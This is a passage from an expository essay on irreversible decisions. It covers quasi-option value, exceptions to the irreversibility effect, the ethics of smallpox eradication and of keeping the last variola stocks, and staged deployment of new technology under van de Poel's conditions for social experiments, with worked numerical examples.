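The correction can be large. Fisher and Hanemann calculated it for a tract of mountain land in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of maize grew, which breeders might use to make maize cheaper to grow. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so development should have waited unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

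Estimates from real decisions are scarce and mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered far less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the value respondents implicitly placed on a year's delay to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

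### Learning only by using the technology

In the model, people learn about a technology's effects whether or not they deploy it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which people can learn only by going ahead. For example, an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land where they grow.

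If learning is dependent, the company in the example would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting would then be worth 2 and irreversible deployment 10, so the argument for waiting no longer holds. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. How much development it justifies depends on how soon further development stops yielding new information. A pilot at a tenth of full scale might reveal as much as full deployment.

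Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was often the more relevant case, but they were thinking mainly of the environmental costs of developing land. It is probably less relevant to new technologies, because many of their effects appear only in wide use. One country or company can sometimes wait and learn from another's experience, but this fails if everybody waits.

Even when learning depends on use, the withdrawable version is still worth 17, because the company learns by using it. The economic argument therefore favours reversible deployment over delay for technologies whose effects appear mainly in use.

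### How good the knowledge has to be

The example also assumes that the company will learn the whole truth in time. Suppose it can wait for a study that is right 80% of the time, whether the effects are good or bad, and that it will deploy only after a favourable report. Waiting is then worth (0.6 × 0.8 × 20) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 25) = 7.6, which is less than the 10 from deploying irreversibly now. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the study's accuracy is above about 91%. A withdrawable version would still be the best of the three options, worth 12.6, if using it gave equally imperfect information.

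Research also costs money, and Fisher and Hanemann note that people should not pay more for information than its expected value, which can be much smaller than the quasi-option value. Deploying without a study is worth 10 to the company, and waiting for a perfect study is worth 12, so the company should pay at most 2 for the study, although the quasi-option value is 10. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information. It measures what the information is worth to somebody who has already decided to wait and has thus given up the 8.

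### Exceptions to the irreversibility effect

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the claim that people who expect to learn more should commit themselves less now. This follows directly in the two-period model because the choice is all or nothing. But many real choices are about how much to deploy, and benefits may not rise in proportion to the amount. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when partial development is possible.

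Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives conditions under which expected learning leads to a smaller first commitment, and others under which it leads to a larger one. Let *x* be the size of the first commitment and *J* the best expected benefit people can obtain afterwards, given *x* and their revised probabilities. The conditions concern the slope of *J*, which is how much *J* changes when *x* rises slightly. Better information makes the revised probabilities vary more from case to case without changing their average. If the slope is a concave function of those probabilities (one that curves downwards), this variation lowers the average slope. An extra unit of commitment is then worth less, so people should commit no more than they would with poorer information. If the function is convex, they should commit no less.

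In one of Epstein's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Savings carried into the third period earn an unknown return, and the saver will learn something about it before the second period's decision. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open, since the saver can later either spend the money or invest it. If the saver does not mind moving spending from one period to another, the prospect of learning should lead them to save more, to be ready for a high return. But a saver who wants steady spending should save less, and so keep fewer options open, because better information will improve the later periods and they want to enjoy part of that gain now.

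Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such exceptions are rare. They define the effect more broadly, as a move towards whichever first choice leaves the most flexibility. This removes another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, in which a firm chooses its machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning may lead the firm to buy more machinery or less. They argue that buying more can be the flexible choice when workers are a poor substitute for machines, because the firm can then produce a wider range of output. They accept the savings example as a real exception but consider it a special case, since analysts normally just add up a project's benefits over time.

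Climate policy is a harder case for the irreversibility effect. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so many economists had assumed that the prospect of better information favoured stronger cuts now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They then added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts now. A plausible reason is that people who expect to learn can plan to cut sharply later if the damage proves serious, instead of cutting moderately in every case.

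Viscusi (1988) found in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* that irreversibility generally favours starting on a smaller scale, but that the fixed costs of adding to a project can make a larger start better. A city laying a water main may reasonably choose a wider pipe than it needs now, because digging up the street again would be expensive.

These results show that a positive value of learning after waiting does not by itself imply that people should commit less whenever they expect to learn. None of the results makes quasi-option value negative.

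### Precautions can be irreversible too

The argument so far assumes that only deployment is irreversible, but money spent on precautions may also be impossible to recover. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers pollutants that accumulate. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, but they may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary.

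*Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, gives the example of replacing coal-fired power stations with gas-fired ones to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. They report that the investment economist Robert Pindyck had found that the harder it is to predict the future social cost of pollution, the longer people should delay paying to reduce it. Saphores and Carr studied a pollutant whose quantity in the environment varies unpredictably. They found that when the variation was small, the two kinds of irreversibility worked in opposite directions and there was no simple effect, but when it was large enough, society should cut emissions immediately.

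Doing nothing can also be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes where pollution has driven out the trout, which may not return even after the water improves because another species has taken their place. An authority that controls the pollution now can stop if it later learns that the controls were unnecessary, but one that waits may lose the trout for good. In Fisher and Hanemann's model, the correction for learning is the value of later information if the authority acts now, minus its value if the authority waits. The correction can favour either course, depending on which one leaves the authority better able to use what it learns.

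The same applies to the 3 that the company in the example pays for a withdrawable version. The technology proves beneficial with probability 0.6, in which case the company has wasted the money. If it could instead deploy the ordinary version and add a means of withdrawal after learning the technology's effects, it would pay only if it needed to withdraw the technology. At a price of 3, this would cost 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and the plan would be worth 18.8 instead of 17. Adding the feature later would be better at any price below 7.5. The control dilemma is a reason to doubt that the price would stay that low.

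### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Economists who study business investment use a similar idea, best known from the 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm that can build a factory now or later is much like the holder of a financial option, who may buy a share at a set price but does not have to. Building the factory uses up the firm's option. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the best result the firm can expect if it can invest now or later and will learn in between, minus the best it can expect if it must invest now or never.

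Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same as quasi-option value, since postponing is valuable only because people learn by waiting. Mensink and Requate (2005) rejected this in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Traeger (2013) set out the general relation between the two values in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that people postpone, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from postponing when people will learn.

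Traeger's formulas give the following values in the company example.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value: deploying now instead of never | 10 − 0 | 10 |
| Quasi-option value: learning, if the company waits | 12 − 2 | 10 |
| Simple option value: being able to deploy later without learning | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value: the best choice with learning and delay, less the best now-or-never choice | 12 − 10 | 2 |

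Traeger's rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, and to deploy now only if the net present value is greater than this total. Here the net present value is 10 and the total is 12, so the company should wait. The simple option value belongs in the comparison because a company that does not deploy today can still deploy later. Without it, the comparison would be a tie, since the quasi-option value is also 10. Under Dixit and Pindyck's approach, a positive option value is enough to show that the company should wait, and its size, 2, is the gain from waiting.

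Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's value the simpler decision rule, and the other two values more informative about what people gain by learning and lose by delay. Readers have to check which definition an author uses. The OECD chapter, for instance, finally defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting compared with the better of two immediate commitments, which would be 2 in this example, not 10.

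### When nobody can give probabilities

Although economists often describe the model as a theory of decisions under uncertainty, it needs a probability for each outcome, so it deals with risk in van de Poel and Robaey's terms. When the probabilities are unknown, which they call uncertainty, people can still compare the choices outcome by outcome, again assuming that they will learn the truth in time.

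| Choice now | Total if the later result is good | Total if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | 28 | −17 |
| Wait and learn | 20 | 0 |
| Deploy the withdrawable version | 25 | 5 |

The withdrawable version is 5 better than waiting in both columns, so it is the better choice whatever the probabilities are. Compared with irreversible deployment, it is 3 worse if the result is good and 22 better if it is bad, so it is better on average unless the probability of a good result is above 0.88. A company that cannot name a single probability may still be confident that the probability is below 0.88. Irreversible deployment is better on average than waiting if the probability is above 0.68, and people who disagree about the technology are more likely to fall on different sides of this lower threshold.

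If people cannot agree even on a range, they might choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here is again the withdrawable version. But this rule adds an attitude to risk that the original argument did not need. Under it, the company would pay almost 8 for the power to withdraw even if the bad result had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

The OECD chapter notes that waiting may reveal the probabilities, in which case the framework remains useful, but that there is nothing to gain from delay if ignorance cannot be resolved. When nobody has thought of an outcome, it is missing from the calculation, which therefore can't show what reversibility is worth. Part of the argument still holds, because an additional option can't make a careful decision-maker worse off except through its price. If two designs cost the same and work equally well, people have good reason to choose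 the one they can withdraw, but how much more they should pay for it depends on harms they have not imagined.

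## When an irreversible choice is justified

The economic case for keeping options open allows an irreversible choice when the drawbacks of keeping a way back outweigh its benefits. One drawback can be that people die while others wait to learn more. Some benefits of a choice also depend on nobody expecting it to be reversed. A prior question is whether irreversibility deserves special attention at all.

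### Why irreversibility matters

Every event is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a couple who spend July in Greece and can never spend that July anywhere else. Similarly, a government can tear up a road it built in May, but it can no longer use the land differently that May. If every act is irreversible when described precisely enough, irreversibility alone cannot be a reason to choose one act over another.

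*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and considers whether each one only describes a change or also evaluates it. Roughly, a physicist calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible because the two will not separate by themselves. A doctor calls an injury irreversible if no treatment can restore the patient, and an economist calls spending irreversible if the spender cannot recover the money. The doctor's use of the word usually implies that the change is bad, while the physicist's does not. Confusing these senses can make a harmless permanent change sound like an injury.

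Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm mean a large and lasting change for the worse. Permanence makes a change worse only if the change is already harmful. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent, but we don't need a special principle to prevent it.

He gives two reasons for treating such harms differently from other serious ones. The first is option value, since people who avoid the harm can still act on what they learn later. This supports paying extra for flexibility. The second is that some things are unique. A species of tiger is not interchangeable with money or with another species, even if people would pay a definite amount to save it. Uniqueness does not determine how much to pay, but it does mean that compensation would not replace what people had lost.

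### Deaths from waiting

Sunstein objects to simple rules of precaution mainly because every option may carry irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting dangers, and nobody can recover the money spent on cleaner equipment. A rule against every step that risks irreversible harm could therefore forbid both making the cuts and failing to make them. Sunstein still judges that the likely damage from climate change justifies the unrecoverable spending.

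The objection is most serious when delay costs lives. Suppose a new medicine would save 10,000 people a year, but critics fear a hidden flaw that could kill a million. Let *C* be the number of lives that a year's delay costs, *L* the feared loss, and Δ*p* the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of that loss. On average, delay saves more lives than it costs only if:

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*, or Δ*p* > 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01

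The delay is therefore justified only if it cuts the probability of the disaster by more than one percentage point. A high probability of disaster is not enough on its own. If the probability is 5% and a year of study would catch the flaw half the time, the delay cuts the probability by 2.5 points and saves 25,000 lives on average, while 10,000 people die because of the wait. If the probability is 1.5%, the same study saves only 7,500. If the flaw would appear only in wide use, a year in the laboratory saves nobody. A fuller calculation would also include the patients who die if a safe medicine is wrongly rejected because of the study.

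The threshold depends heavily on the size of the feared loss. If critics feared 100,000 deaths, the delay would have to cut the probability by ten percentage points. If they feared the death of all eight billion people, cutting the probability by one in 800,000 would be enough. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so the calculation offers little guidance about the largest imaginable disasters.

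It also counts all deaths equally, though many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A regulator who gave deaths caused by the medicine twice the weight would need a cut of only half a point. Consent matters too, because patients may accept a risk for themselves that they have no right to impose on others.

Defenders of reversible options can accept all of this, since delay is only one way to keep an option open. Doctors might give the medicine first to the patients in greatest danger. If this saved 6,000 of the 10,000, and the feared disaster could come only from wide use, delaying the wider release would have to cut the probability of disaster by only 0.4 percentage points to be justified.

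Some defenders of precaution also argue that authorities have tended to act too late against harmful products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists among the motives for precaution that people often disregarded early warnings and suffered avoidable damage, as happened with asbestos. Such cases show that authorities can be disastrously slow to restrict a harmful product, but not how often they have been too slow to permit a good one, partly because nobody can usually identify the people whom earlier approval would have saved.

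### Benefits that depend on permanence

Some benefits are available only to people who give up the chance to change their minds. A promise that the promiser can cancel at will is hardly a promise, and a supplier is unlikely to build a factory for a customer who may leave next month.

The eradication of smallpox is a large-scale example. By one estimate the disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that smallpox had been eradicated. The definition it used, quoted in *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024), required a "permanent reduction to zero" of infections worldwide, after which "intervention measures are no longer needed".

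Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox only because its eradication was permanent. By the 1950s the Soviet Union and the United States had eliminated the disease at home, but they kept vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. The United States spent about $150 million a year on vaccination and import controls, or roughly a billion dollars in today's money, according to Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*. The eradication programme therefore cost less than two years of that spending. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* cites an estimate that eradication has prevented 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries.

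At that rate, postponing eradication for a year to look for hidden drawbacks would have allowed about 1.5 million more deaths. Even if people had feared a drawback that would kill ten million, the delay would have been justified only if the year's study cut the probability of that drawback by at least 15 percentage points.

Ending routine smallpox vaccination had a drawback, because the vaccine also protects against the related monkeypox virus. *Diagnostic and vaccination challenges in the PPR pre-eradication era* attributes the return of that virus partly to the loss of immunity after vaccination stopped. The review recommends checking which other viruses a vaccine suppresses before ending its use. But ending routine vaccination still left a way to respond, since doctors can vaccinate people at risk.

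The best reply to the argument from commitment is that people can commit to a goal and remain flexible about how to reach it. The smallpox campaign's staff did this when they developed "ring vaccination", vaccinating an infected person's contacts and the people around them instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. They also kept looking for cheaper methods.

Committing to a goal is riskier when the benefit arrives only at the end. An earlier campaign against yaws, a painful infection of the skin and bones, cut cases by around 95% but did not eradicate the disease. Caplan and Mamo warn that long and complex eradication campaigns, such as the one against polio, can wear down the commitment of funders, health workers and governments. A permanent goal therefore needs a realistic chance of success as well as a large reward.

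### The remaining smallpox virus

The campaign aimed to end smallpox permanently, but governments kept variola, the virus that causes it. The number of laboratories holding variola fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. One stock is now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

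Keeping the virus is the reversible choice, because the laboratories can destroy it at any time. But the same reasoning applies every year, and so far it has always led to postponement. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* recounts that the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, recommended that all stocks be destroyed on 30 June 1999. The Assembly then authorised "temporary" retention until 2002 at the latest, as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) records, and extended it in 2002. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy the virus, but set no date.

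Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox virus argue that it is no longer needed. Scientists have its full genetic sequence, and manufacturers can make vaccine without it. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, notes that a review commissioned by WHO concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, told The Independent, "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it". *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds the political argument that other states or terrorists might use the American and Russian stocks to justify developing biological weapons.

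Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argues for keeping the virus. Variola alters the human immune response in ways scientists are only beginning to understand, and studying this may require the intact virus. Weinstein also points out that laboratories can now recreate smallpox or something like it. Researchers have since made the related horsepox virus from scratch, in work published in 2018.

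The possibility of recreating variola weakens the case for destroying the stocks and the case for keeping them. Destruction would give less protection than it once would have, because someone could recreate the virus. It would also be less final, because scientists who urgently needed the virus could make it, although WHO's rules currently forbid this. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether current research is worth the risk of an escape or theft from the two laboratories.

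Keeping the live virus has probably brought some benefit. In July 2018, American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most members of WHO's advisory committee on variola research then saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved. Members disagreed about the need for it in developing diagnostic tests. Most still wanted it for antiviral research and thought it important to license a second drug that worked differently. American regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021.

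The laboratories still have the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee has since advised, by consensus, keeping it for research on smallpox preparedness and on mpox, the disease that monkeypox virus causes. The World Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans another review in 2029, or sooner if needed. Mpox outbreaks are a serious reason for research, but the purpose of keeping the variola virus has broadened since the Assembly first called retention temporary. Without a specific goal or end date, the laboratories could keep it indefinitely.

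### Who holds the option

Keeping an option open can be dangerous if others might misuse it. Destroying every sample of a virus, for example, removes the risk of theft. The power to repeal mistakes also lets a later government repeal safeguards just as easily. Someone who trusts today's decision-makers more than tomorrow's therefore has a reason to make a good choice permanent.

Making a choice permanent to stop the wrong people from reversing it depends on a judgement about those people that may be wrong. It also binds later decision-makers who know more or have better motives. It is often better to restrict who can reverse the decision, for example by requiring several bodies to agree and to publish their reasons, although these restrictions will also delay a justified reversal in an emergency.

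Bergen's histories of nuclear power show that whether a programme could be stopped depended heavily on who had power and information. In India, the Department of Atomic Energy and the prime minister controlled most decisions, and secrecy left critics with little information to use against the programme, which continued. In the United States, opponents could go to court under new environmental laws, while safety rules raised costs and discouraged investors. Nuclear expansion there had stopped by the end of the 1970s. Critics of nuclear power can regard this as a successful correction, while supporters can regard it as the loss of a low-carbon source of electricity.

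Russia and the United States, the two countries that hold the smallpox virus, have also been leading advocates of keeping it. Dawn reported a stormy WHO discussion in 2011 in which other countries wanted the stocks destroyed. Every country bears some of the risk of an escape, because routine smallpox vaccination has ended.

Countries are not equally prepared for that risk. WHO estimated in its 2019 report that stockpiles worldwide held 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine. WHO itself had 2.8 million in Switzerland, and France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States had pledged another 27 million. A country without its own supply would depend largely on these doses, about 5% of the total. WHO thought this might be enough for an outbreak, given the size of the other stockpiles and the possibility of producing more vaccine. Even so, countries with no stockpile have good reason to demand a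 say in how long the virus is kept.

### Exits that nobody has tested

A claim that a technology is reversible can make people careless. Developers may take a risk they would otherwise avoid because they believe they can withdraw the product, and regulators may approve it for the same reason. If nobody has ever tried to withdraw it, they may all be wrong to rely on being able to.

The earlier example of a company choosing between a permanent technology and a withdrawable one can show how much this matters. Deploying the withdrawable version was worth 17, on the assumption that withdrawal always worked. Let *q* be the probability that it works when the company needs it. If it fails, the company suffers the full loss of 25, which happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − *q*). The withdrawable version is then worth:

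17 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 25 = 7 + 10*q*

Waiting was worth 12 and irreversible deployment was worth 10, so the withdrawable version is better than waiting only if withdrawal works more than half the time. If it works less than 30% of the time, the company would do better to save its money and deploy the ordinary version, and better still to wait. A company that overestimates how often withdrawal works may therefore choose the worst option, believing it to be the best.

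Testing can reveal the mistake while it is still easy to correct. The company could withdraw the product from one site for a week to see whether staff can still do the work without it. WHO takes similar precautions with smallpox. Its teams inspect both laboratories every two years, and the inspectors who visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction. Vaccine holders periodically test whether their doses remain potent. WHO has also published a plan for sending vaccine to countries that need it, and in 2019 it was preparing exercises to test the plan.

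But such checks cover only what people know about. In 2014, staff at a laboratory in Maryland found 16 old vials, and tests showed that six contained live variola. The official belief that only two laboratories held the virus had been wrong for decades. A plan to destroy all remaining stocks would have missed these vials.

### Bergen's three dilemmas

Even a carefully tested way to withdraw a technology has drawbacks that better planning cannot always remove. Bergen describes three dilemmas that arise when people try to make one reversible.

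Bergen's reversibility paradox is an internal dilemma in which a better way to undo a technology's effects can itself become hard to abandon. He compares this to how additional safety systems can make a nuclear reactor so complex that it becomes less safe.

The stability a technology needs to work also makes it harder to change, so making it as reversible as possible could make it less effective.

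The ethical dilemma comes from Bergen's reading of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom each person has an unlimited responsibility to others. People need technology to meet that responsibility, since they cannot feed or treat millions of strangers without it. But any large system treats people as general cases and so fails some of them. Those people must be able to object and have the system changed. Bergen finds no formula for how much of a system's capacity to help should be given up to keep it open to change.

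One plausible approach is to prioritize stopping a technology while it is still spreading, and to prioritize undoing its effects once most of the harm comes from what it has left behind. A country with nuclear waste, for instance, still has to deal with it after closing its last reactor.

### Requirements for an irreversible step

Together, these arguments suggest what advocates of an irreversible step should have to show.

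1. The benefit depends on permanence, or a reversible alternative would cost more than it is worth. The alternatives should include a limited or temporary version of the same step.
2. Waiting would probably cost more than it would save. This requires an estimate of what people could learn in the time and whether they would act on it.
3. If the step turned out to be a mistake, people would still have some way to limit the harm. Where the loss would be unique, such as the extinction of a species, advocates also have to justify it without assuming that money could make up for it.
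4. The people who would bear the loss have had a real say, and somebody who does not stand to gain has checked the estimates.

If inaction would also cause irreversible harm, people who want to wait should have to meet the same requirements as those who want to act. Otherwise, the outcome may depend only on which choice people call "doing nothing".

Smallpox eradication does well on the first three conditions. Countries could stop vaccinating only if the disease was gone for good, delay would have caused an enormous number of deaths, and doctors could still vaccinate people if the disease returned. The case that it meets the fourth rests mainly on decisions by governments, which did not always represent the people their health workers vaccinated.

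The case for destroying the remaining virus is less clear. Destruction must be permanent to eliminate the risk of a laboratory losing control of the virus, and scientists could probably recreate variola if they had to. Whether waiting is still worthwhile depends on what the laboratories have left to learn. Supporters of retention should therefore name the research that needs live virus, explain why substitutes won't work, and give a date by which they expect to finish.

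## Starting small and scaling up in stages

Even if a technology can't be made fully reversible, it may still be possible to limit its release. In staged deployment, developers first release the technology to a small population or area and expand only if they are satisfied with what they observe there. A company that enters ten cities in ten months on a fixed timetable, whatever happens in the first, is launching slowly but is not staging its deployment in this sense.

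Suppose a company installs its new boiler controller in 500 homes before offering it to five million. A fault that ruins boilers can then ruin at most 500 of them. The company can also compare these homes with homes that don't have the controller. If boilers are breaking down in both groups, the cause may be something else, such as a cold winter. The company can also withdraw the controller cheaply, since engineers have to visit only 500 homes and it can still make the old model.

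### From piecemeal reform to social experiments

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued for reforming one limited part of society at a time, which he called "piecemeal social engineering." His argument also applies to technology. People who change everything at once can't easily tell which change caused which result, and their mistakes may be too large to correct. The political scientist Charles Lindblom similarly thought that planners usually do best to take small steps and learn by trial and error, because they can never gather and process all the information they need.

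The comparison group comes from a more formal tradition. Researchers in the Income Maintenance Experiments, which ran in the United States between 1968 and 1982, used control groups to measure a policy's effects.

Van de Poel combines these ideas in his view of new technology as a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental if people have operated it too little to judge its social risks and benefits from experience. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, whereas a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have very little experience of storing the waste for the thousands of years it requires.

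On this view, releasing a technology with uncertain effects is an experiment even if nobody calls it one, because some of the effects will surprise people. Developers can only choose whether to run the experiment deliberately. To do so, they have to treat the people involved acceptably and design the experiment so that they learn from it.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

To work out what acceptable treatment requires, van de Poel started with medical research. He read three sets of rules for experiments on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and matched their articles to four principles from medical ethics. He then adapted the resulting duties to technology, where risks are often collective and sometimes unknown.

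| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that respects privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Conscious scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in<br>7. No undermining of resilience |
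| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Informed subjects<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Influence for subjects over the experiment<br>13. A right for subjects to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, or additional protection or particular benefit for them<br>15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversibility of harm, or compensation where that is impossible |

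Containment reduces the harm an experiment can do at its present size. For instance, the boiler company might fit a separate cut-off valve in each of the 500 homes. Conscious scaling limits harm by enlarging the experiment in deliberate steps, so that the company learns from 500 homes before it risks 5,000.

Even a small trial can fail the flexibility condition, for instance if the company signs a ten-year contract for the controller's parts. The resilience condition covers unexpected dangers, which containment may miss because designers build barriers against the hazards they know about. Householders with a spare electric heater, for example, can cope with many kinds of boiler failure, including ones the company never considered.

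The ninth condition is necessary because a technology often has no single experimenter. In a clinical trial, a qualified doctor is responsible for what happens, but a new kind of vehicle may involve a manufacturer, a city, an insurer and a road authority, and each may assume that another is watching for accidents.

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience. The conditions can conflict. For example, if dissatisfied householders use their right to withdraw, those who remain will be happier than average and the controller will look better than it is. The company should therefore let people leave, ask them why, and keep counting them in the results.

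### Consent outside the laboratory

Medical researchers normally ask each participant for informed consent. The textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, by Martin and Schinzinger, proposed the same principle for experiments with technology, but van de Poel finds it unworkable there. Developers often cannot identify everyone their technology might affect. Even if they could, requiring individual consent would give each person a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. The information people need to give informed consent may also not exist, since nobody yet knows the risks.

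Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel objects that they did not specify whether the group must agree unanimously or by majority. Requiring unanimity may be too strict, he says, while a majority decision may no longer count as consent. His own framework requires a democratic body to approve the experiment. A majority could still sacrifice a few people for the common good, so he adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and the conditions on justice.

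Mollen's doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), shows how hard it is to protect people in this way when developers test technologies in streets, homes and shops. Such tests often "couple" two choices that people could previously make separately. When a city tests sensors in a street, for example, residents can no longer walk there without becoming research subjects. Mollen thinks coupling is more troubling when the choice it affects is more important, and when people have less control over it. Moving out of one's home to avoid a test is a much larger burden than avoiding one street for a month.

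Live-in laboratories are homes that researchers use to test new technologies on the residents. Research rules normally let participants leave at any time without penalty, but a resident who leaves a live-in laboratory loses a home and faces the expense and psychological strain of moving. Mollen argues that these burdens are a penalty and also limit the resident's freedom to refuse, so a formal right to withdraw does not make participation voluntary.

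Researchers also face what Mollen calls the identification problem. They may not know who has walked past a sensor or shared a road with a self-driving car, so they can't inform those people, ask for their consent or check that subjects were selected fairly. Mollen still wants such research to continue, under independent oversight and new rules, because it can reveal things that laboratory work cannot. One of the thesis's examples is generative AI, where laboratory tests of large language models can't reveal everything because the models' internal workings are opaque and new behaviour can emerge.

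These objections apply at least as strongly to an immediate full launch, which makes everyone's choices depend on one another at once. But a pilot also raises a problem of fairness, because a few people bear the risk while everyone else learns from the results. A developer can reduce this unfairness by compensating participants for any harm, offering them the benefits first and holding the next trial somewhere else. Testing repeatedly on people who have little power to object would increase it.

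### What a pilot is worth

The earlier example of a company with an irreversible technology can show the value of starting small. Deploying everywhere at once was worth 10 on average, with a 0.4 probability of losing 25 later.

Suppose the company can instead run a pilot at one tenth of full scale. The pilot is permanent, so the company will bear a tenth of any later loss even if it never expands. It earns 0.8 now instead of 8. If the pilot reveals in time whether the technology is good, the company expands only if it is.

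| Choice now | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere | 8 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 25) | 10 |
| Run a pilot that reveals the truth | 0.8 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 2.5) | 11.8 |
| Run a pilot that reveals nothing, then expand | 0.8 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 25) | 2.8 |

The informative pilot is better than full deployment even though the company gives up 7.2 of its early earnings. It also reduces the largest possible total loss from 17 to 1.7. With the uninformative pilot, the company gives up the same earnings and still risks the whole later loss, so it would have done better to deploy everywhere at the start.

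Most real pilots are somewhere in between. Let *m* be the probability that the pilot misses a bad result, and suppose it never raises a false alarm. If it misses the bad result, the company expands and loses 25 instead of 2.5. The pilot is then worth:

11.8 − 0.4 × *m* × (25 − 2.5) = 11.8 − 9*m*

In this example, a pilot is better than full deployment only if *m*, the chance that it misses serious harm, is below 0.2. Above that, it provides too little information to justify the caution.

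The best size for a pilot depends on the same trade-off. If a pilot at a fraction *s* of full scale revealed the truth, it would be worth 12 − 2*s*, so the company should make it as small as possible. But a smaller pilot usually misses more, and below some size the loss of information outweighs the reduction in harm.

A pilot is most useful when the company cannot rely on withdrawing the technology. The withdrawable version was worth 7 + 10*q*, where *q* is the probability that withdrawal works, so the informative pilot is worth more when *q* is below 0.48.

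### Harms that a pilot misses

A pilot can miss a harm because the harm is rare. If each user independently has a probability *p* of suffering it, the probability that none of *n* users does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5%, a common statistical threshold, when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

If a pilot with 3,000 users finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 people harmed among 100 million users. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 by the same standard, the developer would need about 300,000 users with no cases of harm. Even that rate would mean 1,000 people harmed among 100 million users.

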